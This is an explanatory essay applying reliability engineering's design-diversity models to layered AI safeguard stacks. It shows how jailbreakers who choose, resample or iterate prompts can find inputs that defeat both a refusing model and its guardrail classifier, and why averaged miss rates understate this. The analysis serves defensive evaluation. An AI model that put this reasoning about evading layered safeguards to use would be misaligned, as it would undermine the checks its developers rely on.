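# Diversity Models and Attackers Who Choose Their Inputs: What Layered AI Safeguards Can Claim

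## How diversity models estimate joint failure

Design diversity is a reliability engineering method for guarding against mistakes in a component's design. A second copy of a program repeats every fault of the first, so engineers of railway signalling, reactor protection and aircraft flight control have sometimes commissioned a second program from a different team, hoping that the two would fail on different occasions. Developers of AI chatbots follow similar reasoning when they train a language model to refuse harmful requests and then place other safeguards around it. They expect two different safeguards to be safer than one because each should miss different things.

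A safeguard stack is a language model with its trained refusals and the filters, classifiers and probes around it. In a typical stack, a classifier reads the prompt before the model does, and the model may then refuse. A probe, which is a small detector that works on the model's internal activations, can run while the model writes its answer, and another classifier may check the answer before the user receives it. Guardrail classifiers are separate models that judge prompts or responses and block the ones they rate harmful. If any one layer can block the exchange, a harmful answer gets out only when all of them miss it, and a jailbreak is an input written to make that happen.

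How much safer the second layer makes the system is harder to estimate. Multiplying the two layers' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent. In that case, if the model wrongly answers one harmful request in a hundred and the classifier misses one in a hundred, both fail on one in ten thousand. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, give an industrial example with three redundant programs, each shown to fail on no more than one occasion in a hundred. Multiplying their rates would support a claim that all three fail together on no more than one occasion in a million.

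Multiplying the components' failure rates is appealing partly because it reduces the testing needed. To have 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a thousand uses, an assessor must see about 4,600 uses in a row without a failure, and a claim ten times as strong needs ten times as many (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). Testing the one-in-a-million claim directly would therefore take about 4.6 million uses, compared with about 460 for each of the three components. But multiplication gives the right answer only if the components' failures are statistically independent.

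### Demands and failures

A demand is one input on which a system must act correctly. It can range from a single call to a program to everything a flight-control computer receives between take-off and landing. For a chatbot, it is one prompt or one conversation. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands a system receives in use, and Q(x) is the probability that the next demand is x.

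In the simplest model, a program either always handles a given demand x correctly or always fails on it. The uncertainty lies in which demand comes next, and Q(x) is the probability that it will be x. The program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the sum of Q(x) over all the demands on which it fails. A pfd therefore describes a program in a particular setting. Littlewood and colleagues stress that the same product can seem reliable to one user and unreliable to another because the two send it different demands.

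A coincident failure occurs when two or more components fail on the same demand. If either of two components can prevent the harm by itself (engineers call this a one-out-of-two system), the system's pfd is the probability of a coincident failure.

### The Eckhardt-Lee result

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave the first formal account of what it could mean for two teams to work independently. They modeled commissioning a program as a random draw from the population of programs that teams might write for a specification, some more probable than others. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the proportion of that population that fails on demand x.

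The model assumes that the versions are drawn independently and at random from the population. It also assumes that the inputs form a stationary, independent series, meaning that each input is drawn from the same distribution Q regardless of earlier inputs.

Now fix a demand x. The first version fails on it with probability θ(x) and so does the second, and since the two draws are independent, both fail with probability θ(x)². So far multiplication is perfectly in order. But nobody knows which demand will come next, so the square has to go into an average over the operational profile:

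P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The second step only rearranges the definition of variance. E[θ]² is the naive product of the two failure rates. Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty θ varies from demand to demand. It is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every demand that can occur is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins that do not influence each other. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. Because both coins are tossed under the same condition, the probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

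Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, express the result as a conditional probability. If one version fails on a demand, the other also fails on it with probability E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. The second term appears because the first failure is evidence that the demand was hard.

The effect can be very large. Littlewood and colleagues work through a toy system with only five possible demands, and the last two columns of the table below show how each demand contributes to the averages.

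| Demand | Q(x) | θ(x) | Q(x)·θ(x) | Q(x)·θ(x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

A single version fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on about 0.0034% of demands (0.0058²). They actually both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often, and when one version fails, the other fails too 64% of the time. Adding the second version cuts the failure rate by only about a third, because nearly all the failures come from two rare demands that most designs get wrong.

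Assuming that versions fail independently can be misleading even when failure rates are low. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population in which the average version fails on two demands in ten thousand and about 99% of demands cause no version to fail. They calculated how many versions, voting by majority, would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. The answer is five if failures are independent and seventeen under their model. They invented the distribution of difficulty across demands because they had little data from which to estimate a real one.

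Any layer in a safeguard stack can usually block an input without a vote, so the stack fails only when every layer fails. If the layers are n versions from one population, the probability that they all fail is E[θⁿ], where θ is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given demand. This probability falls as n grows, but never below the probability of meeting a demand that every design in the population gets wrong.

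### Two design populations

In the Eckhardt-Lee model all versions come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each version its own. The idea is that a manager can force diversity by imposing, say, a different programming language or testing regime on each team. Development process A then has the difficulty function θA, and process B has θB. On a fixed demand, independently developed versions fail together with probability θA(x)θB(x), and the average over demands is:

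P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than it would if failures were independent. Suppose two kinds of demand are equally common. Versions from A fail with probability 0.10 on every demand of the first kind and 0.02 on every demand of the second, and for versions from B these probabilities are swapped. Every version then has an average failure rate of 6%, so two versions would fail together on 0.36% of demands if their failures were independent. Two versions from A actually fail together on 0.52% of demands, while a version from A and a version from B fail together on only 0.2%.

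Researchers have observed negative dependence in practice. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a follow-up to an experiment in which teams in England, Norway and Finland had each programmed a nuclear reactor protection system. The researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often pairs of faults caused failures together. The correlations ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. In the strongly negative pairs, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so at least one of the two programs was right on any given input.

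That mechanism is rather special, and Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system. Estimating the covariance requires many versions from each process, which only experiments supply. Even without data, a mixed pair is never worse than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because 2θAθB can never exceed θA² + θB². But it can be worse than the better of those two pairs. If B's programs are much less reliable than A's, the manager may do better to commission two from A, however differently B's programs fail.

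Both formulas average twice, once over the versions that teams might have written and once over the demands that might arrive. Littlewood and Miller point out that there is a precise duality between the two choices. The double average suits a manager who has yet to commission anything. It is much less use to somebody holding two finished programs, since some pairs never fail together and others always do. For one known pair the average over versions drops out. Let ωA(x) be 1 if program A fails on x and 0 if it does not, and likewise for B, and let PA and PB be the two programs' own failure probabilities. Littlewood and colleagues show that:

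P(both fail) = PA·PB + Cov(ωA, ωB)

The formula has the same form, but the covariance now depends on which inputs make both of two particular programs fail and how often those inputs occur under the profile. Two programs that never fail on the same input have a negative covariance even if the average pair in their population does not. Eckhardt and Lee compare inferring from such a pair that the population is unusual to declaring a coin biased after two heads in two tosses.

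A deployed safeguard stack is closer to the known pair than to one drawn at random, because its components are already built and stay fixed until the next update. The only distribution left in the equation is Q(x), the distribution of inputs, and an attacker who chooses the prompt does not draw from it.

### Two experiments on random inputs

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separate teams make the same mistakes. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to the same specification without communicating with each other. The program takes a set of radar points and decides whether to authorise the launch of an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

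The hypothesis that versions fail independently was rejected. Salako and Strigini summarise the result: the probability that a pair of versions failed together was far higher than the square of the average failure rate, though still far lower than the average failure rate of a single version. Littlewood and colleagues report that systems of three programs with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but that some of these triples were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

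Critics at the time objected to the use of students instead of professional developers. Bishop points to a problem with the task itself. Its specification is full of logical ORs, and an OR masks an error in one input unless all the other inputs are false. The same data determine when this masking occurs in every program, so unrelated internal errors tend to surface on the same test cases. Bishop's analysis suggests that this effect could raise the rate of coincident failures by a factor of ten or a hundred. On this view, the launch interceptor task may be close to a worst case. But masking is not the full explanation, because later experiments on tasks with little room for it also found dependent failures. In a NASA experiment on an inertial guidance program, the average group of three voting versions still failed a quarter as often as a single version.

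Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the launch interceptor experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and gave each configuration one attempt at the original specification. The 48 programs that passed the 200-case screen were then tested on a million random inputs.

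At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 115 such inputs. This comparison understates the dependence among most of the programs, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times. The reported rates imply that about 85 of the expected 115 are chance overlaps between that program and the others. The gap is far wider among the 13 programs written in Pascal, which had 419 coincident failures against an expected 2.7.

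Much of this comes from one geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen launch conditions call for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the language or the tool did not reliably prevent the error. Ron and colleagues examined 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs had failed on exactly the same inputs.

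Majority voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a triple, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible triples never failed. Diversity explains only 1,548 of those, in which at least two programs failed, but never on the same input. The other 10,296 each contained at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that had no failures, so they could not have lost a vote.

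Ron and colleagues used a single specification and one program per configuration, so the exact counts would probably change on a rerun. Both experiments also took their inputs from a fixed random generator, which satisfies the assumption of a stationary input series. But the results are weak evidence of how often the programs would fail together on a real interceptor's radar data.

### From software versions to safeguards

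When the diversity model is applied to a safeguard stack, the language model is one version, a guardrail classifier is the other, and the demands are harmful requests. The language model (the generator, G) fails on a request x if it gives the harmful answer. The classifier (C) fails if it lets the exchange through. In a coincident failure, both fail on x and the user receives the harmful answer. The two come from different development processes, so the Littlewood-Miller equation is the natural choice, with θG and θC as the difficulty functions.

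The closest classical precedent is a main program with a checker attached. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, observe that engineers who are sceptical of twin programs accept checkers as self-evidently good practice. They quote an influential earlier paper, which argued that a checker does something essentially different from the program it checks and so "may reasonably be expected to make different errors". Popov and Strigini are wary of this argument because equally reasonable intuitions about separate programming teams had turned out to be wrong. The case for putting a classifier beside a refusing model is much the same as the case for checkers.

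They work with a quantity called coverage, the probability that the checker raises an alarm given that the main program has failed. In these terms:

P(both fail) = P(generator fails) × (1 − coverage)

The condition "given that the main program has failed" can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a model answers 2% of the harmful requests in a test set, and a classifier run on the whole set misses 5%. The classifier is only needed on the 2% that the model answers, and those may well be the requests whose purpose is hardest to make out. If it misses 30% of them, 0.6% of the requests in the set get through, whereas multiplying 2% by 5% gives only 0.1%. The calculation should therefore use the classifier's miss rate on the requests the model answers, rather than its miss rate on harmful requests in general.

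The analogy is loose in several places. One component composes an answer and the other decides whether to block, whereas all the versions in each classical experiment performed the same task. Popov and Strigini distinguish complete checkers from partial ones, which are deliberately specified to leave some errors undetected. A classifier that screens only for weapons-related content is partial in this sense. On a request for help with fraud, its θC is 1 by design, which leaves the stack with only one effective layer. A classifier that blocks everything has a θC of zero, so a classifier's failure rate means little without its false-alarm rate, which the joint-failure equation omits.

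The classifier may also receive the response, in which case it judges the prompt and answer as a pair, and the distribution of pairs depends on which model wrote the answers. Popov and Strigini show that, for checkers in general, changing the main program changes the checker's demand profile even when the users' demands stay the same. A developer who swaps in a new language model therefore cannot assume that the miss rate measured with the old one still holds. Language models also usually sample their answers at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. For such a model, failure on x is a probability even when the model and prompt are fixed.

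The least comfortable part of the mapping is the population of independent teams, because there isn't one. Salako and Strigini call the classical premise the independent sampling assumption, and they doubt it even for human programmers, who share an education and reference books and receive the same corrections to the specification. One company may build both the model and the classifier, with overlapping training data and a single written policy on what counts as harmful. Under such conditions the two can fail together on a fixed prompt more often than θG(x)θC(x), and the equation gains a third term:

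P(both fail) = E[θG]E[θC] + Cov(θG, θC) + E[Cov(G, C | x)]

In the last term, G and C equal 1 when the generator or the classifier fails and 0 otherwise, so the term is the dependence that remains once the prompt is fixed, averaged over prompts. Contact between the two teams might make it positive by spreading one misreading of the policy to both layers. Contact might also make it negative by letting the classifier's developers train on the prompts that the model gets wrong, and Salako and Strigini find that deliberate negative dependence between developments can improve the expected reliability of a pair. Strict isolation also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because separating the teams would have restricted the communication that catches errors in the requirements.

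Knowing that the layers differ isn't enough to determine any of these terms. A developer with one model and one classifier has to count the joint failures directly, and the count will depend on which prompts the test includes.

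## What happens to the equations when an attacker chooses the input

The diversity models assume that the next demand comes from a distribution, Q(x), that does not depend on how the components fail. A reactor, for example, produces pressure readings regardless of which ones the protection software mishandles. But an attacker trying to jailbreak a chatbot looks for prompts that the safeguards mishandle, and can reword the same harmful request until one version gets through. Q(x) then describes the attacker's behaviour, which may change after the developer has measured it.

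*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the multiplication rule to layered defences against attack, and notes that the result needs correcting when the layers don't fail independently. But each layer's miss probability is an average over some collection of attacks, so correcting for dependence doesn't help much if the attacker sends a different collection.

### Three measures of joint failure

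Suppose a developer commissions one component from process A and one from process B, as in the Littlewood-Miller model, and either component can block a harmful exchange. The chance that an input gets past both depends on who picks the input and what that person knows.

If the input comes from the operational profile, the chance is the average from the original equations:

J_avg = Σ Q(x)·θA(x)·θB(x)

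Now consider an informed attacker, who knows which demands such components generally find hard, perhaps from practising on similar systems, but has no access to the deployed pair. With a single attempt, the best choice is the demand on which the product of the two difficulties is largest:

J_max = max over x of θA(x)·θB(x)

A searching attacker can try inputs on the deployed components themselves. With unlimited attempts, this attacker succeeds whenever the two have any failure in common:

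J_any = P(at least one input x defeats both A and B)

All three quantities refer to the same set of reachable inputs, meaning those a user could submit. Each quantity is at most as large as the next.

J_avg is a weighted average of the products θA(x)θB(x), so it cannot exceed J_max, the largest of them. The two are equal only if every demand that can occur under the profile has that largest product.

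Let x* be the demand that the informed attacker would choose, so that J_max is the probability that both components fail on x*. Whenever both fail on x*, there is at least one input on which both fail. J_any is the probability that such an input exists, so J_max is at most J_any.

Of the two averages in the original equations, the informed attacker removes the one over demands but has to choose before knowing which versions the developer received, so the average over versions remains. The searching attacker removes both averages. With ωA and ωB again recording whether each component fails on x, the difference lies in the order of two operations:

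J_max = max over x of E[ωA(x)·ωB(x)]

J_any = E[max over x of ωA(x)·ωB(x)]

In the second line, the attacker chooses x after the draw. For any particular pair, the maximum is 1 if the two components share a failure and 0 if they do not. J_any is a probability only for a developer who does not yet know which kind of pair the teams will deliver.

The toy system with five demands, which Littlewood and colleagues use to illustrate the Eckhardt-Lee model, is small enough to calculate all three. Its population contains only four possible programs:

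| Program | Probability that a team writes it | Demands on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 and 4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 5 |

Two independently drawn programs fail together on 0.37% of random demands, which is J_avg. An informed attacker would send demand 4, which defeats 70% of programs and therefore 49% of pairs. A searching attacker does slightly better and defeats 58% of pairs, which is J_any. This includes the same 49%, where both programs come from the first three rows and fail on demand 4, and another 9% where both teams write program 4 and fail on demand 5. In the remaining 42% of pairs, only one team writes program 4, and no input defeats both programs.

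In this example, most of the damage comes from knowing which demand to send, and access to the deployed pair adds little, but access can add much more in other cases. With 100,000 possible demands that each defeat 1% of the programs from either process, the product of the difficulties is 0.01% on every demand, so J_avg and J_max are both 0.01%. J_any depends on how the failures cluster within programs, which the difficulty functions don't describe. If 1% of programs fail on every demand and the rest never fail, two programs share a failure only when both always fail, so J_any is also 0.01%. If each program's failures are instead scattered independently over the demands, a pair shares ten failures on average, and J_any is above 99.99%.

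The programs in this second example meet Eckhardt and Lee's condition for independence, because every demand is equally difficult. A developer could meet that condition, multiply the failure rates correctly, and still deploy a pair that a patient attacker is almost certain to defeat.

### An example with three types of request

Suppose harmful requests come in three types. Most are ordinary, some have odd wording, and a few are hard, meaning both the model and its classifier often get them wrong. Requests of the same type are equally difficult, and on any given request the model and the classifier fail independently.

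| Type | Q | θA | θB | θA·θB | Q·θA·θB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.989 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | about 0.00000001 |
| Odd | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

Averaged over the profile, A fails on about 0.0011 of requests and B on about 0.0009. Multiplying the two gives a joint failure rate of about one in a million, but the last column adds up to about 3.1 in 10,000, more than 300 times as high. Nearly 97% of these joint failures come from the hard requests, although only one request in a thousand is hard.

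An attacker who sends only hard requests succeeds 30% of the time. That is almost a thousand times the joint failure rate in normal use and about 300,000 times the figure from multiplication. The components are the same, but the profile now puts all its weight on the table's row for hard requests.

Salako's *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (2012) bounds and maximises the expected joint failure rate under various constraints, and one of its results is a demand profile that makes this rate as large as possible. If nothing constrains the profile, the worst one puts all its weight on the demand with the largest product of difficulties. An attacker can find it without solving an optimisation problem, by noticing which type of request tends to work and sending only that type.

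Forced diversity can remove this advantage. In the earlier example of two processes with opposite weaknesses, the product is 0.2% for both types of demand, so an informed attacker gains nothing by preferring either type. Tailored diversity aims for this by choosing each layer to be strong where the other layers are known to be weak. It evens out the products across types, but within each type a deployed pair may still share failures that an attacker could find by searching.

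### Why the covariance disappears on attack traffic

When all the requests are hard, A fails on 50% of them and B on 60%. Both components fail on 30% of requests, which is the product of the two rates, so the covariance term is zero.

The covariance is zero because covariance measures how two quantities vary together, and here neither varies. Every request in the attack traffic has a θA of 0.5 and a θB of 0.6. One constant difficulty would be enough, since the covariance of a constant with anything is zero. This is Eckhardt and Lee's condition for independence again. Easy requests still exist, but the attacker has given them zero probability.

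The next table compares the same two components under three mixtures of traffic. The correlation is the covariance of the events "A fails" and "B fails", rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

| Traffic | A fails | B fails | Product of the rates | Both fail | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.0001% | 0.031% | 0.0003 | 0.31 |
| Half ordinary, half hard | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 15% | 0.075 | 0.38 |
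| Only hard | 50% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is lowest in the row where the stack performs worst. A tester who collected only hard prompts would find no correlation between the layers, and might report that they fail independently and so complement each other well. In normal use the same layers have a correlation of 0.31. Low correlation on attack traffic is therefore not evidence of diversity, because leaving easy requests out of the sample can produce it. Grouping requests by difficulty has a similar effect, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that in one study of a seven-layer stack almost every association between layers disappeared after this grouping.

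Eckhardt and Lee warned against a related mistake when they wrote that "a low coincidence of errors does not describe independence". Two programs may rarely fail together and still do so far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Conversely, failures on the hard requests can be independent and still coincide 30% of the time.

Real attack prompts are unlikely to be equally difficult. For a known pair of components, such as a deployed stack, Littlewood and colleagues divide the demands into classes and split the covariance in two:

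P(both fail) = PA·PB + cov₁ + cov₂

The term cov₁ measures how much the two components' failure rates rise and fall together from one class to the next, and cov₂ is the average dependence that remains within the classes. An attacker who stays inside one class makes cov₁ zero but leaves the dependence within that class in place. A clearly negative covariance within a class of hard prompts would mean that each layer tends to catch what the other misses. A value near zero is much less informative. The joint failure rate on those prompts matters more than their covariance.

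Littlewood and colleagues also suggest a practical use for the classes. Requests in the same class probably cause similar trouble for both components, so their failures within it should be positively dependent if they are dependent at all. On that assumption the joint failure rate is at least

Σ P(A fails | class i)·P(B fails | class i)·P(class i)

and a regulator can refuse any claim of a lower rate. In the three-type example this limit is 3.1 in 10,000. It relies on P(class i), though, which is now up to the attacker. For a stack under attack, the corresponding limit is the largest product in any single class, or 30%.

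The one-in-a-million estimate is wrong because its miss rates come from normal use. With miss rates from the requests the attacker sends, the product rule gives the right answer for the attack, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

### Finding a shared failure by chance

So far the attacker has needed to know something about which requests are hard. Persistence can replace that knowledge. Let q be the total probability, under whatever distribution the attacker samples from, of the inputs that defeat both deployed components. One random attempt succeeds with probability q and fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so:

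P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a pair has q = 0.00031, the average in the three-type example, someone who draws requests from the normal profile and learns nothing between attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding within 10,000 attempts. The chance reaches 50% after roughly 2,200 attempts. A developer who had multiplied the failure rates would have put the chance of success within 10,000 attempts at only about 1%.

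An attacker who knows which requests are hard still needs far fewer attempts. If the deployed pair jointly fails on 30% of hard requests, an attacker who sends only those has a 96% chance of success within nine attempts. An undirected attacker eventually reaches almost the same probability, so keeping the weak spots secret protects a stack only if something else limits the number of attempts. If the provider closes each account after 100 failed attempts, an attacker with one account has about a 3% chance of success at q = 0.00031, but an attacker with a hundred accounts has a 95% chance.

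The formula applies to one deployed pair, and q can differ between pairs from the same processes. Suppose half of all pairs have no shared failures and the other half have a q of 0.00062, which keeps the average at 0.00031. Ten thousand random attempts would then defeat nearly every pair in the second group and none in the first, for an overall success rate of about 50%. The average joint failure rate is therefore a poor guide to the success of repeated attempts unless the developer also knows how q is distributed.

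Averaging the formula over all the pairs the two teams might deliver connects J_avg with J_any. With one attempt, the average chance of success is the average of q, which is J_avg when the attacker samples from the normal profile. As k grows without limit, the formula tends to 1 for every pair with a positive q and stays at 0 for the rest, so the average tends to the share of pairs that have some shared failure, which is J_any. In the five-demand toy system, a random searcher succeeds 0.37% of the time with one attempt, 26% with 100, 52% with 1,000 and 58% with 10,000. Before the thousandth attempt, the random searcher overtakes the informed attacker, whose single attempt succeeds 49% of the time.

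Repetition is even easier against a language model that samples its answers, because the attacker may not have to change the prompt. If a prompt always gets past a classifier that reads only prompts, and the model gives the harmful answer one time in a hundred, sending the prompt 100 times has about a 63% chance of producing that answer at least once. For such systems, the definition of J_any must state a minimum probability with which an input defeats both components, because otherwise any prompt with even a tiny chance of success would count.

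All of this assumes that the components stay the same during the search. If the provider notices the attempts and retrains the classifier, q changes, though the provider may not know whether it rose or fell.

### Systems built to have no shared failures

Choosing the input gives the searching attacker no advantage if, and only if, no reachable input defeats both components. Each component may fail on a large set of inputs, as long as the two sets do not overlap. Then q is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. Neither low correlation nor a low average joint failure rate guarantees this.

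Some pairs of faults in the reactor protection experiment that Bishop describes had this property by accident. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006) set out to build it in deliberately. Their co-author John Knight had run the launch interceptor experiment with Nancy Leveson. An N-variant system runs two or more variants of the same server program side by side. One component copies every input to all the variants, and a monitor compares their behaviour. If they diverge, the monitor treats this as a sign of attack, stops the variants before they can send any output or change anything outside themselves, and restarts them in a clean state.

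The variants come from a mechanical transformation of a single program, not from separate teams, so they share the original program's bugs. The transformation changes the effect of an attack on one of those bugs.

In the simplest transformation, one variant uses only memory addresses whose first bit is 0, and the other uses only addresses whose first bit is 1. Ordinary requests work the same way in both, because a well-behaved program's behavior does not depend on where its data are stored. But an attack that depends on a fixed address fails in one of the variants, because the address is invalid there. The operating system reports the illegal access, and the monitor stops both variants. A second transformation puts a tag in front of every instruction, using a different tag for each variant, and checks the tags as the program runs, so code that an attacker has injected cannot carry the correct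 tag for both.

Cox and colleagues state two properties that together rule out a successful attack of a given class. The first, normal equivalence, requires the variants to remain in equivalent states as long as nobody has compromised them. The second, detection, requires any input that compromises one variant to put another into a state that the monitor recognises as an alarm. If both hold, no input in the class can compromise the system unnoticed, however many inputs the attacker tries and however cleverly the attacker chooses them. This remains true even if the attacker has read the source code and knows exactly how the variants differ, whereas defences that randomise a program's layout fail once somebody discovers the secret layout.

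But the guarantee is narrow. Splitting the addresses does not stop memory attacks that use only relative positions, and tagging does not stop attacks that reuse instructions already in the program. The address argument also assumes that the attacker must supply the whole address, including its first bit. Cox and colleagues could not fully prove normal equivalence for a real server, so their prototype compared the variants at each system call, and they relied on informal arguments for what happened between calls. Two transformations that are each sound can also be unsound when combined. To detect a class of attack, the system needs two variants that differ only in the transformation aimed at that class, so their general scheme for n transformations uses n + 1 variants.

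Cox and colleagues tested an early prototype on a small server with a deliberate flaw and on the Apache web server with a known vulnerability in its encryption library. They could tailor an attack on the small server to either variant, but each version of the attack crashed the other variant, and the monitor detected it. In a later version built into the Linux kernel, splitting the addresses increased response time by about 18% on a lightly loaded server and cut throughput by 48% on a saturated one, mainly because every computation had to run twice. An attacker can still force repeated restarts, but Cox and colleagues count it as a success when an attack that could have stolen or altered data only interrupts the service.

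Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, extended the method to a class of attacks that corrupt a program's data. They describe it as redundancy, which forces the attacker to compromise several variants with the same input, plus tailored diversity, which makes that impossible for the chosen classes of attack. This is the strictest form of tailored diversity, because each variant is certain to fail safely exactly where the other is vulnerable.

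### Why learned safeguards have no comparable proof

A language model and a guardrail classifier are arranged in much the same way, in that an attack has to get past both with the same exchange. But they have nothing like the first bit of an address, which has two possible values that a short argument can deal with in turn. Whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning and often on its context, and no one has a formal definition of harm that covers every wording. Even with a definition, the developer would have to show that no prompt can cause both a harmful answer from the model and a wrong verdict from the classifier. Training fits both components to examples, and a good score on a sample of prompts does not show what they do on other prompts.

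The difference between the two components does not supply the missing argument either. Cox and colleagues considered running one variant on an x86 processor and the other on a PowerPC, whose instruction sets are so different that most malicious code for one would probably contain something invalid on the other. They rejected the idea because they would have had to prove that no string of bits could be both a successful attack on one chip and a valid program on the other. The winners of a 1984 programming contest had already written a sequence of bytes that was valid code on both the Vax and the PDP-11 and did different things on each. The same problem applies to a model and a classifier with different architectures and training data. There may be good reasons to expect them to share few failures, but those reasons do not prove that they share none.

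Reliability engineers have another way to rule out shared failures, which is to make one of the components perfect. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a conventional component A together with a component B so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may plausibly contain no faults at all. Nobody can be certain that B is perfect, so an assessor gives a probability that it is not. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, recall the bound that follows in such cases:

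P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

The pair cannot fail if B is perfect, and if B is imperfect, the bound uses the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does. The resulting multiplication rule does not require the two components to fail independently.

When an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures, the bound loses the factor P(A fails) and becomes J_any ≤ P(B is not perfect). P(A fails) is an average over the operational profile, and the attacker can look for inputs on which A is certain to fail. P(B is not perfect) does not depend on the profile, because a perfect component has no failures to find. If A fails once in a thousand demands and an assessor gives B a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000 for random demands but one in 100 for a searching attacker.

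A learned classifier seems unlikely to benefit from even this weaker bound. Littlewood and Rushby base the claim of perfection on extreme simplicity and extensive analysis, and a neural network that judges free text offers neither. Once testers find one harmful exchange that the classifier lets through, the probability that it is imperfect is 1 and the bound is uninformative. A simpler rule, such as a filter that blocks one exact string, could plausibly be perfect at that narrow task, but an attacker can usually ask for the same information without using the string.

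### Shared failures that may be too costly to find

J_any gives the attacker unlimited attempts, so one may object that it is irrelevant in practice. A shared failure does no harm if nobody can find a prompt that triggers it, just as a password protects an account as long as guessing it takes too long. If q is one in a trillion, a random searcher needs about three trillion attempts for a 95% chance of success, and a provider could reasonably ignore that searcher.

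This argument has some merit. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that the number of inputs that get past every layer at once can be far smaller than separate tests of each layer would suggest. Odd wording that gets past one layer may be what another flags. A second layer can therefore multiply the attacker's work even if it does not make success impossible. Cox and colleagues knew of no program that ran on both the x86 and the PowerPC, although they thought one could exist.

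But a small q shows only that a shared failure is hard to hit by chance. Random typing would practically never have produced the program that ran on both the Vax and the PDP-11, but its programmers could write it because they understood both machines. The comparison with passwords also holds only for chance guesses. A well-designed password system gives no hint of how close a wrong guess was, so an attacker can do little except keep guessing. A chatbot's reply to a failed attempt may contain a partial answer or a reason for the refusal, and an attacker can use either to choose the next prompt. When attempts build on one another like this, 1 − (1 − q)^k no longer describes the chance of success, which may be much higher.

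Attackers can also share what they find. One person may spend weeks finding a prompt that works and then publish it, after which everyone else needs only one attempt until the provider blocks it. For a learned stack, then, the objection changes the question from whether a shared failure exists to how much effort it takes to find one, measured in attempts, time or money. That effort depends on the attacker's skill and access as well as on the safeguards, and neither θA nor θB gives any information about it.

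## Whether attackers can be modelled as a random source of demands

A jailbreaker's prompts can reasonably be described with a probability distribution even though each is chosen deliberately, on the argument Littlewood and Strigini (2004) make about attackers in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. They conclude that the diversity models carry over to security. They recall a similar dispute about software, in which some engineers called failures "systematic" and saw no place for probability, because a program that fails on an input will fail whenever the same conditions recur. Littlewood and Strigini reply that there was still uncertainty to describe, since nobody could say which inputs would arrive next or which of them would expose an unknown bug.

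Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to attacks. The attacker may know exactly what comes next, but the system's owner does not, and the probability expresses the owner's uncertainty. It is a Bayesian probability, or strength of belief, so it can apply to an event that happens only once. The attacker is also uncertain, but about the system's weaknesses rather than the next move.

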